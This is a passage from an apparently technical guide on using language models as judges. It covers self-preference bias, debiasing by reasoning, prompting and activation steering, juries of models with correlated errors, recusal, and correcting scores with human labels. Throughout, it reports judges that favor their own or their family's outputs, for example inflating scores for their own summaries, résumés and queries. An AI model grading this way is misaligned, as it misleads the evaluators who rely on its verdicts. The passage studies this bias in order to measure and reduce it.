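With reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B picked its own wrong answers slightly less often, but it became much better at rejecting other models' wrong answers. As a result, its excess, meaning how much more often it picked its own wrong answers than other models', doubled. Qwen2.5 14B improved just as much on other models' wrong answers and got worse on its own. Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers half as often, but it had no excess before, so the improvement came from better judging rather than less self-favoring bias.

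Shared belief would explain the Qwen results, because a judge that works through a problem again will often repeat its own mistake but not another model's. The stricter version of the control, which compares only answers with the same mistake, could test this. The figures also need some caution because the two runs did not cover the same cases. Qwen2.5 7B had 29 wrong answers without reasoning and 148 with it.

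Models trained to reason at length provide weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues measured a bias of 0.124 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B and 0.090 for the ordinary version, a gap about the size of the measurement error. They still suggest that stronger reasoning may make a model overconfident in its own solutions, because the reasoning version scored between 0.34 and 0.54 on three types of task. But those three types make up 86 of the 100 questions, so the scores are hard to reconcile with an overall bias of 0.124, and the suggestion is not a sound basis for conclusions until someone resolves the discrepancy.

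Reasoning can still make a judge more accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tested nine debiasing strategies on five judges, measuring how often their verdicts matched known labels. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs from 58.0% to 65.2%. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, it raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. The other four judges gained at most 2 points on MT-Bench and 4 on LLMBar, gains too small to rule out chance.

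Soumik also tested a protocol similar to the per-criterion one, in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria and then gives a verdict. On MT-Bench, this changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was significant. The best result came from combining criteria and reasoning in one prompt and asking for a verdict with the answers in both orders, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0% for about a tenth of a cent per comparison. But this combination declares a tie whenever the two verdicts differ, which is always wrong on a benchmark without ties, such as LLMBar, where it lowered Llama 3.3 70B from 66.5% to 53.5%.

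These results show little about self-preference, although Soumik tested for it. Fifty pairs compared an answer by Gemini 2.5 Pro with one by Claude Sonnet 4, and another 100 pairs included answers by GPT-4o and Llama. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The paper reports only that preferences varied and did not consistently follow the judge's own family, and the scores for each judge are only in the released data. The ranking of the nine strategies is based on agreement with labels, so it doesn't show which of them reduces self-preference. The test would also miss all but large effects, because GPT-4o and Llama each have only 50 pairs that include one of their own answers, and some pairs may not be equal in quality since the models wrote the answers independently.

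Reasoning can also strengthen other preferences that a judge's own answers may satisfy. In Soumik's tests, reasoning weakened Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the formatted version. But it moved GPT-4o from near neutrality on length (−0.04) to a preference for longer answers (+0.26). Such a shift would favor a judge that writes long answers, whether or not it recognizes its own text.

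### Telling the judge to ignore the author

A more direct approach is to tell the judge not to consider who wrote the text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tried this on résumé screening, where applicants and employers may be using the same model. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was widespread and had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write their own versions and then act as judges. After controlling for quality, they found that major models had a preference of 67% to 82% for their own version over the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

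Xu and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the judges to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its substance. They also combined the judge's vote with those of smaller models. Across all the judges, these changes reduced the preference for their own text over human text by 17% to 63%. Even a 63% reduction would leave a preference of 80% at about 30%.

The researchers intended both remedies to act on self-recognition, but the results could have another explanation. GPT-4o had the strongest preference for its own résumés over human ones, yet it did not consistently prefer them to other models' versions. It may simply like the polished prose that many models write. An instruction to consider substance would weaken that preference even if the judge did not know who wrote each résumé. An evaluator could test this by measuring how the prompt changes the judge's preference for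 another model's version over the human one. If that preference falls as much as the preference for the judge's own version, the instruction has made the judge less impressed by polish and has not reduced self-preference specifically.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt told the model that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs and that it should beware of this, but should still choose its own summary if that was objectively better. In cases where the model had chosen its own summary but a panel of three other models preferred the competitor's, the warning reversed none of the votes. Unlike the résumé prompt, which asked the judge to look at something else, the warning drew its attention to authorship. That may explain the result, but so could differences in the models and tasks.

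### Shifting the judge's activations

Barzdukas and colleagues used the warning mainly as a baseline for steering, which changes a model's activations at run time without changing its weights. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM news articles, and Llama judged the pairs in both orders. The researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order and used the panel's majority verdicts to sort the rest into unjustified votes for Llama's own summary, justified votes for its own summary, and justified votes for GPT-3.5's.

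They built the steering vector, the list of numbers that they add to the activations, in two ways. In contrastive activation addition, they recorded the activations at the last ten token positions of a layer, averaged them over the unbiased verdicts, and subtracted the average over the biased ones. The resulting vector points from biased toward unbiased judging. While the model judges a new pair, they multiply this vector by a small number, such as 0.1, and add it to the activations at that layer.

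The other method learns the vector by gradient descent with the model's weights frozen. Starting from cases where Llama was most confident in an unjustified vote for itself, it adjusts the vector to minimize

loss = −log P(panel's choice) − log(1 − P(judge's original choice)).

This makes the panel's choice more likely and the judge's original choice less likely. The method needs far fewer examples than averaging.

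Three of the four steering vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes. Fine-tuning the model on the panel's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, reversed 49%. The claim that steering works far better than its alternatives is based on these figures, which leave out the votes that were already right. The table adds the results for those votes, in percent. Its last column is a calculation for an imaginary test with 100 cases of each kind, in which the unaltered judge gets 200 of the 300 right.

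| Method | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for the competitor reversed | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49 | 11 | 8 | 230 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 | 187 |
| Averaged vector, authors labeled | 97 | 93 | 20 | 184 |
| Learned vector, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 | 200 |
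| Learned vector, authors labeled | 23 | 78 | 83 | 62 |

The averaged vectors made Llama vote against its own summaries almost regardless of quality. This removes unjustified votes for itself, but so would always choosing the other answer. Fine-tuning reversed fewer unjustified votes but did much less damage, and it is the only method in the table that would make the imaginary judge more accurate. Its advantage may be overstated, because Barzdukas and colleagues describe training on all the examples of the three kinds, so the model may have already seen the test cases.

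(The table leaves out the warning prompt. According to the published figures, it reversed none of the unjustified votes for Llama's own summaries but all of the justified ones, which is hard to believe. If that row gives the share of correct votes the judge kept, the warning simply had almost no effect.)

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that a judge's justified and unjustified votes for itself may correspond to different directions in its activations, or to something that no single direction captures. They also show that steering moved the judge's average probability of choosing itself toward the panel's. This is limited reassurance, because the average can match the panel's while individual verdicts are wrong.

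The evidence comes from one small judge, one opponent and one summarization dataset. The method also requires access to the judge's activations, so it can't be used on judges available only through a commercial interface. The examples used to build the vector were not screened using the control with other models' inferior answers, so the vector may partly capture ordinary misjudgment. Several of the same researchers developed that control in a later paper, where they argue that steering needs training examples chosen with it.

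The labels are an even larger problem. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with 84.7% of those that favored Llama's summary and 90.5% of those where Llama and the panel both chose the competitor's. They agreed with the panel on only 43.8% of the supposedly unjustified votes, where Llama chose its own summary and the panel chose the competitor's. If people always picked one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama on the other 56.2%. Reversing 97% of these votes, regardless of which summary people preferred, would then lower the judge's agreement with people from about 56% to 44% on the cases that steering was supposed to fix.

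## Using a jury of several models

The measures described so far leave the verdict to one model, so any bias they miss affects the score in full. A jury dilutes a bias that only one of its members has. But it improves accuracy less than one would expect from the number of judges, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Members, scores and votes

To build a jury, the evaluator picks several judges, usually from different developers, and sends them all the same prompt and answers. Each judge scores the answers without seeing the other verdicts. A script then takes the majority if the verdicts are yes or no, or the average if they are grades.

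In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed this design when most evaluators relied on GPT-4 alone. Their jury had three small models from different families: Command R from Cohere (the researchers' employer), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Candidate models looked up relevant passages and answered factual questions from three collections. Human annotators, who did not know which model had written each answer, decided whether it contained the reference answer, and the judges made the same decision. The table gives each judge's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa.

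| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Jury of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury agreed with human judgments more than GPT-4 did on all three collections. Part of that lead came from GPT-4's prompt, since GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink the question. The jury's lead over its best member was much smaller, at 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA Haiku did better alone. But the best member was Haiku on two collections and Command R on the other, and an evaluator without human labels would not know which to pick.

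The jury's errors were also more even across candidates. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge gave a candidate with the accuracy according to people. On harder HotpotQA questions that require several lookups, the standard deviation of this gap across candidates was 2.2 points for the jury and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least even judge. On another set of such questions, models that were both candidates and judges gave themselves more inflated scores than any other judge gave them. The same pattern appeared on difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although people had ranked it fourth, and the jury's ranking correlated better with the human one than GPT-4's did (0.917 against 0.817). These comparisons do not control for ordinary mistakes, so some of the inflation may come from judges that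 fail to spot their own errors.

The jury cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo, which cost $10 and $30. The saving came from using small models. A jury of three leading models costs about three times as much as one of them.

### Nine judges, about two independent votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a larger jury with the best single judge, a stricter standard. The nine judges came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labeled 1,000 items from each of three collections of short language puzzles, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The judges also chose which answer was better in each of 1,000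 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Jury of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The jury did about as well as the best judge on MNLI and worse on the other tasks. But it beat the average judge, whose accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%.

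Kohli traces the shortfall to shared mistakes. For each judge, write 1 for every question it gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right. The error correlation between two judges is the correlation between their two lists, and it averaged 0.391 on MNLI. This reduces what each extra judge adds. If every judge's error has variance v and any two judges have error correlation r, the average error of k judges has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. The average of n independent judges would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

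n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

At a correlation of 0.391, three judges are equivalent to 3 / 1.782 = 1.68 independent votes, five to 5 / 2.564 = 1.95, and nine to 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56.

The effective number of votes measures how precise the jury's average is, not how often its majority is right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a model that predicts the majority's accuracy. In this model, each question has its own probability that a judge gets it right, near 1 for easy questions and low for hard ones. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, and the error correlation determines how widely they vary. On juries made of repeated answers from one judge, the model's predictions were always within two points of the observed accuracy. The next table applies the model to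 judges that are each right 70% of the time.

| Judges | Effective votes | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, error correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 1.68 | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 1.95 | 83.7% | 73.1% |
| 9 | 2.18 | 90.1% | 73.7% |

The model also predicts that all nine judges will be right on 32% of questions and all wrong on 4%. The shares in Kohli's MNLI data were 29% and 5.1%, so this simple description of shared errors fits reasonably well.

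Kohli's simulation of independent judges gave each judge separate error rates for three levels of difficulty, with difficulty measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three levels and 13.5% with ten, so a finer measure might explain more. Some of the "errors" are also doubtful, because on 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators chose the winning label. But RewardBench has clearer labels, and its error correlation was higher, at 0.440.

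Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the effective number of votes, to 1.94, and cut the jury's accuracy to 69.2%.

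Newer and stronger judges share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, only slightly more often than a single judge. Combining six leading models with five small open-weight ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, because strong and weak judges make different mistakes. However, the majority of that mixed jury was right on 91.5% of pairs, less often than the majority of the three strongest judges alone.

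### Why cleverer vote counting did not help

Kohli also replaced the simple majority with three other methods. The first, Dawid-Skene, dates from 1979 and estimates each judge's error rates and the right answers together, from the votes alone. The second weights each judge by its accuracy on labeled items. The third gives less weight to judges whose errors are correlated.

On MNLI, these methods scored 70.7%, 72.2% and 72.4%, compared with 72.0% for majority vote. Weighting by correlation gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI, and it requires labels to set the weights. Kohli reports that the more stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

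A weighting method can only choose among the answers that received votes, so no weighting could have corrected the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong. If the judges had erred independently, fewer than one such item would be expected. Dawid-Skene has a further weakness because it assumes independent errors and so treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. A judge that shares the others' mistakes will look reliable, while one that is right against the majority will look unreliable.

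Hossain and colleagues instead filtered the verdicts, keeping only those backed by judges that usually make different mistakes. On eight sets of factual claims, neither of their two filters beat a simple majority vote. In some of their data, a group of similar judges misled the jury. Removing one such group corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts on RewardBench. That count leaves out the pairs the majority got right, so it does not show whether removing the group would help overall.

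### What averaging removes

Verga and colleagues report a benefit from juries, while Kohli reports almost none, but the studies measured different things. Kohli's judges labeled sentences and pairs of answers with known preferences, and the study did not test whether a judge favors its own model family. Verga and colleagues compared judges that scored their own answers. A jury can reduce favoritism even when it is no more accurate than its best member, because each judge favors a different candidate.

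Suppose three judges, from model families A, B and C, each add 6.7 points to any output from their own family, the average lift that Awuni and colleagues measured. Four equally good candidates, one from each of these families and one from family D, deserve 70 points each. If judge A scores alone, candidate A gets 76.7 and the others get 70. If the evaluator averages all three judges' scores, candidates A, B and C each gain about 2.2 points (6.7 / 3) and candidate D gains nothing.

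Among the three represented families, the favoritism cancels out. Candidate D still unfairly trails by 2.2 points, about twice the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0. Adding a fourth judge from family D would put all the candidates level again, each about 1.7 points above what it deserves. If two of the three judges came from family A, candidate A would gain 4.5 points, so a jury with several judges from one developer can bring back much of the bias it was meant to reduce.

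If all three judges also add 5 points to any long answer, the average still contains the full 5 points, as it would with thirty such judges. Averaging also fails to remove the advantage a candidate gets from making mistakes that the jurors share. A jury therefore works best against bias that comes from a judge recognizing its own style or from text being more predictable to models of the same family, and least well against bias that comes from shared beliefs.

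Majority voting and averaging dilute a small bias by similar amounts. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one of three judges has a 6.7-point bias and votes for its favored answer 56.7% of the time. Its vote decides the majority only when the other two judges split. If their votes are independent, they split half the time, and the bias shifts the jury's verdict by 3.35 points. If their votes have a correlation of 0.391, they split about 30% of the time, and the shift is about 2.0 points, close to the 2.2 points from averaging.

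The choice between averaging scores and taking the median matters more when a judge occasionally inflates a score by a lot. If one judge gives its own answer 10 and the other two give it 6, the average is 7.3 but the median is 6. With grades from 1 to 5, three judges often give three different scores, which leaves no majority, so Verga and colleagues averaged them. The median would also have worked, and it protects better against one extreme score.

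### Judges that sit out their own family's outputs

An evaluator can remove family preference more directly through recusal, in which no judge scores outputs from its own family. In the example, judge A would no longer score candidate A, and the 6.7-point bonuses would disappear. But different judges would then score different candidates, and judges differ in severity. Suppose judge A scores everyone 4 points too high, judge B is accurate, and judge C scores everyone 4 points too low.

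| Candidate | All three judges score | Own family's judge sits out | Sitting out, with severity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.2 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| B | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| C | 72.2 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| D | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

When all three judges score every candidate, leniency and severity affect all candidates equally. With recusal, candidate A loses its lenient judge and candidate C loses its severe one. Candidate C now leads candidate A by 4 points, almost twice the 2.2-point effect of the jury's favoritism. A team that uses recusal and averages the remaining raw scores can therefore make its ranking worse.

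In this example, the evaluator can estimate severity from candidate D, which all the judges scored. With more candidates, a statistical model can use all the overlaps between judges at once. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this with many-facet Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing. For grades from 1 to 5, the model assumes

log [P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)] = quality of the output − severity of the judge − severity of the criterion − threshold for the step from c to c + 1.

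If two judges differ by 1 in severity, the lenient one's odds of giving an output a 4 rather than a 3 are about 2.7 times the other's. Fitting the model to all the grades gives an estimate of each output's quality that accounts for who graded it. This works only if the judges are linked by shared outputs, either directly or through other judges. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether one judge is more severe or had worse outputs to grade.

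The model also assumes that a judge is equally severe with every output, and a judge that favors its own family breaks this assumption. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that a poor fit is information about the raters and that analysts should not adjust the model to remove the misfit. The evaluator can therefore check for favoritism by fitting the model to the scores from unrelated judges, predicting the scores that each judge would give its own family, and comparing them with the actual scores. If the actual scores are consistently higher, the judge is favoring its family.

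Recusal causes a different problem when verdicts are yes or no, because it leaves a jury of three with two members. If the rule still requires a majority, both remaining judges must vote yes. Suppose that each judge passes an output 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.391 between their verdicts. At least two of three judges will pass it 72.2% of the time, but both judges on a jury of two will pass it only 57.2% of the time. A candidate related to one of the judges would lose 15 percentage points because of the voting rule alone. Counting a split vote as half a pass brings that candidate's average to 70%. Replacing the recused judge with a reserve keeps the rule the same for every candidate.

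In pairwise judging, excluding judges related to either candidate would leave only judge C to compare A and B. Removing a judge from the whole evaluation is often simpler. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests an agent that maintains software documentation, uses three judges from three families other than the agent's. A fourth judge, from the agent's family, grades the same material, but its verdicts do not count toward the main results. This related judge did not consistently favor the agent. Of the factual statements on which each reached a verdict, the related judge called 63% correct and the jury called 81% correct. In 48 of 192 comparisons, the jury preferred the agent's text and the related judge did not, while the reverse happened 4 times. But when they compared answers from before and after the agent's repairs, the related judge preferred the repaired version in 30 of 35 pairs and the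 jury in 25.

This design works well when a team evaluates one system. A leaderboard with models from every major developer may have no capable judge unrelated to all of them. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are, therefore keeps the related judges and checks the results without them. Four of its candidates came from the same provider as one of the judges. Removing that judge gave no evidence of self-preference in their ranks, but the paper notes that this check misses score changes too small to change a rank. Removing a judge also changes the jury's overall preferences. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, removing one family from a balanced jury changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

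### Unanimous juries and minimum scores

In some tasks, wrongly accepting an output does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A database query that runs but returns the wrong figures can mislead everyone who uses them, whereas a rejected query only needs a person to review it. For such tasks, an evaluator can require every judge to approve an output.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on SQL database queries. Fifteen open-weight models each wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop, and the researchers ran the queries on ten test databases to see whether the results matched those of a correct query. The six most accurate models then judged their own and one another's queries, 492 in all, in every possible jury of one to six members.

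Judges working alone differed widely. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also over 60% of the wrong ones. The best unanimous juries of two or three were a small improvement, accepting almost all the correct queries and somewhat under 60% of the wrong ones. With four or five judges, the false positive rate became low and fairly uniform, but the juries also rejected more correct queries. The study did not test majority voting, so it does not show that unanimity is better.

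As an example of the trade-off, suppose three judges each accept 95% of correct queries and 30% of wrong ones, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.391.

| Rule for three judges | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 96.1% | 27.8% |
| Unanimity | 90.1% | 11.9% |
| Unanimity, if verdicts were independent | 85.7% | 2.7% |

Requiring a unanimous verdict cuts wrong acceptances by more than half but sends 6 more correct queries in every 100 to a person. A team that assumes the judges are independent will expect less than a quarter of the wrong acceptances it actually gets.

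Unanimity also limits the effect of a self-favoring judge. If one of three judges always accepts its own queries, those queries need only one more vote to pass under majority rule. Under unanimity they need both other votes, so the judge's favoritism removes only one possible veto. Ullah and Serwadda report that the strongest models usually judged their own queries well, while CodeLlama 34B could not tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones. These results for individual models are noisy, however, because the best models solved almost all the requests and so each produced only a few wrong queries on which to measure a false positive rate.

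For grades, the equivalent of unanimity is to take the lowest score any judge gives. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of 340 law exams, compared ways of pooling scores and found that the minimum agreed with human experts better than any single judge did. An inflated score has no effect if another judge gives a lower one. But the harshest judge always sets the result, so a judge that marks down a competitor lowers that competitor's score by the full amount. Taking the minimum suits tasks where judges are generally too lenient, which an evaluator can check on a few dozen expert-graded answers.

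### How many judges are worth paying for

At an error correlation of 0.391, going from one judge to three adds 0.68 effective votes for two extra calls per verdict. Going from three to five adds 0.27, and going from five to nine adds 0.23. For accuracy alone, there is little reason to use more than three judges. In Kohli's nine-judge jury, removing any one of six judges raised accuracy, by 1.3 points in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

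Adding judges also dilutes family preference. If each judge comes from a different family and favors its own family's candidate by 6.7 points, an unrepresented candidate is 2.2 points behind a represented one with three judges, 1.3 behind with five and 0.7 behind with nine. The gap keeps shrinking as more judges are added, but they have to be good enough not to lower the jury's accuracy.

Asking one judge several times is a poor substitute for a jury of several models, even when sampling makes its answers vary. Yang, Hou and Yang had Qwen3-1.7B judge each item of LLMBar one, three and five times and took the majority. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Errors in the Qwen3 judges' repeated answers had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Repetition would also leave any self-preference in place, because every vote comes from the same model.

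*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that take the median of their members' grades on seven sets of graded data. No jury was reliably more accurate than its best member, even with more expensive models as judges.

A small set of human labels helps more than extra judges do, because the evaluator can use the labels to choose the jury's members. In *DistressBench*, a test of how models reply to people in a suicidal crisis, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) compared all 455 possible juries of three with clinicians' labels on 75 conversations. The best jury, made up of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, had an average kappa of 0.732 with individual clinicians, compared with 0.640 among the clinicians themselves. When the researchers chose the jury on some conversations and tested it on others, its kappa was still 0.726, so the choice was not mostly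 luck.

Llama 4 Maverick scored worst of the 25 candidates on the same benchmark, mainly because it often failed to notice the crisis, yet it was part of the best jury. A model's skill at a task is therefore an unreliable guide to its value as a juror. Maverick's inclusion also raises the question of whether the jury favored Meta's models, since the three top-scoring candidates also came from Meta. Rein and colleagues repeated the scoring with a jury that shared no judges with the original and got nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.996), so the ranking does not depend on Maverick.

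For most evaluations, it is sensible to start with three judges from three developers, chosen for accuracy on the task, and a few hundred labeled questions. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized with 200 to 300 items. The evaluator can use the same labels to check whether the jury beats its best member. If it doesn't, and that member is unrelated to any candidate, the evaluator can use it alone and save two-thirds of the calls. This requires a clear lead, because with 200 labels an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points.

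### Reading agreement and disagreement

Disagreement among the judges is a good sign that a question is hard. In Kohli's MNLI data, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others. An evaluator who can get only a few human labels should use most of them on items where the judges disagree.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. This is a reason to check some unanimous verdicts by hand before using jury consensus in place of human labels.

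Counting every vote as separate evidence can make a small difference between candidates look significant. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers. Counting these as 1,000 independent votes put the result 2.03 standard errors from an even split, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging the votes on each pair first put it at 1.52, below the threshold. In 28% of such samples, the difference was significant only when the votes were counted separately. Evaluators should therefore average the votes on each question before calculating the uncertainty across questions.

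Disagreement among the judges can also reveal family preference without any human labels. Suppose three judges pass or fail answers to 500 questions, and judge A is the only one to pass candidate A's answer on 30 of them. Judge A may favor its relative, it may be lenient with everyone, or candidate A may write many borderline answers. To separate these explanations, the evaluator makes the same count for the other judges and for the unrelated candidate D. Say judge A alone passes 12 of D's answers, judge B alone passes 14 of A's and 12 of D's, and judge C alone passes 13 of A's and 15 of D's. Judge A's count is 18 higher for its relative than for D, while the other judges' differences are +2 and −2, which average to zero. Judge A has probably given its relative about 18 extra passes in 500, or 3.6%, and a person can read the 30 answers that only judge A passed to see whether they deserved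 to pass.

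## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Human labels on a sample of the answers can reveal mistakes that all members of a jury make, which the jury cannot correct or detect from its votes alone. The evaluator can use the labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong about each candidate, then adjust that candidate's score. The method suits averages, such as a benchmark score or a win rate, but cannot determine which of two particular answers is better because it leaves individual verdicts unchanged.

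### Drawing the sample and labeling it

The judge first scores every answer. The evaluator then draws a random sample of each candidate's answers, and annotators label them by the criterion the judge used. The sample has to be random because a judge may err much more often on hand-picked odd cases than on ordinary answers. The annotators should not see the model's name or the judge's verdict, since knowing the verdict may lead them to agree with it and make the judge look more accurate than it is. The labeled answers and the judge's verdicts on them form the calibration set.

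The evaluator should tune the judge's prompt on a separate set of labels and finalize it before using these labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that such corrections are valid only if the predictions, here the judge's verdicts, do not depend on the data used for the estimate. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt until the judge matches 200 labels, then estimates the judge's error rate from the same 200, will get a rate that is too low.

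A judge's rate of agreement with humans is a poor guide to the accuracy of the scores it produces. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with humans on 85% of answers can still put a candidate's score up to 15 points too high or too low. The score is too high if most of the judge's errors are wrong answers it accepted, and too low if most are right answers it rejected.

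Accurate judges can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every candidate answers correctly every question the judge does, plus some others. Each additional correct answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong, so the best candidate gets the lowest score. In a more realistic case, Dorner and colleagues graded MMLU's top ten models against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of the questions, and the ranking changed a great deal.

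### The correction from error rates

Take a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Let θ be the true share of right answers, t the true positive rate (the share of right answers that the judge accepts) and f the false positive rate. The judge then accepts a share

p = θ × t + (1 − θ) × f

of all answers. The evaluator can read p off the judge's verdicts and estimate t and f from the calibration set. Solving for θ gives

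θ = (p − f) / (t − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models used as judges. Their example is a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its raw score is too high for any candidate that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any that is right more often. In a simulation of this judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

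The denominator, t − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the estimates, by a factor of 2 at J = 0.5 and 10 at J = 0.1.

A team that only needs a pass or fail can use the same relation to convert its limit on failures into a limit on the judge's flag rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If a model may fail on at most 5% of prompts, and the judge flags 80% of real failures and 6% of good answers, the judge would flag 0.06 + (0.80 − 0.06) × 0.05 = 9.7% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. The team should therefore compare the judge's flag rate with 9.7%, not 5%, and leave a margin for the uncertainty in the 80% and 6% estimates.

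### Each candidate needs its own error rates

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. If that holds, one calibration set works for every candidate. A judge that favors its own model's answers violates this assumption, because its errors also depend on which model wrote the answer.

For example, take two models that are both right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from either model, but it accepts 40% of its own model's wrong answers and 20% of the other's. Its own model scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%, and the other scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. An evaluator who pools the labels finds a false positive rate of 30% and applies it to both:

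- judge's own model: (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 66.7%
- other model: (0.62 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 53.3%

The false gap has grown from 8 points to 13.3. Separate rates give the correct value of 60% for both, since (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.60 and (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60.

The pooled correction fails in the same way whatever the numbers. When two candidates share the same t and f, subtracting their corrected scores leaves

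corrected gap = raw gap / (t − f).

If a judge is imperfect but better than chance, t − f lies between 0 and 1, so correcting with pooled rates always widens the measured gap between two candidates and never reverses their ranking. This is right when the judge has the same error rates on both candidates, because its errors then shrink the real gap. But the correction also leaves the ranking unchanged when the judge favors one candidate, however strongly.

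### The correction from average error

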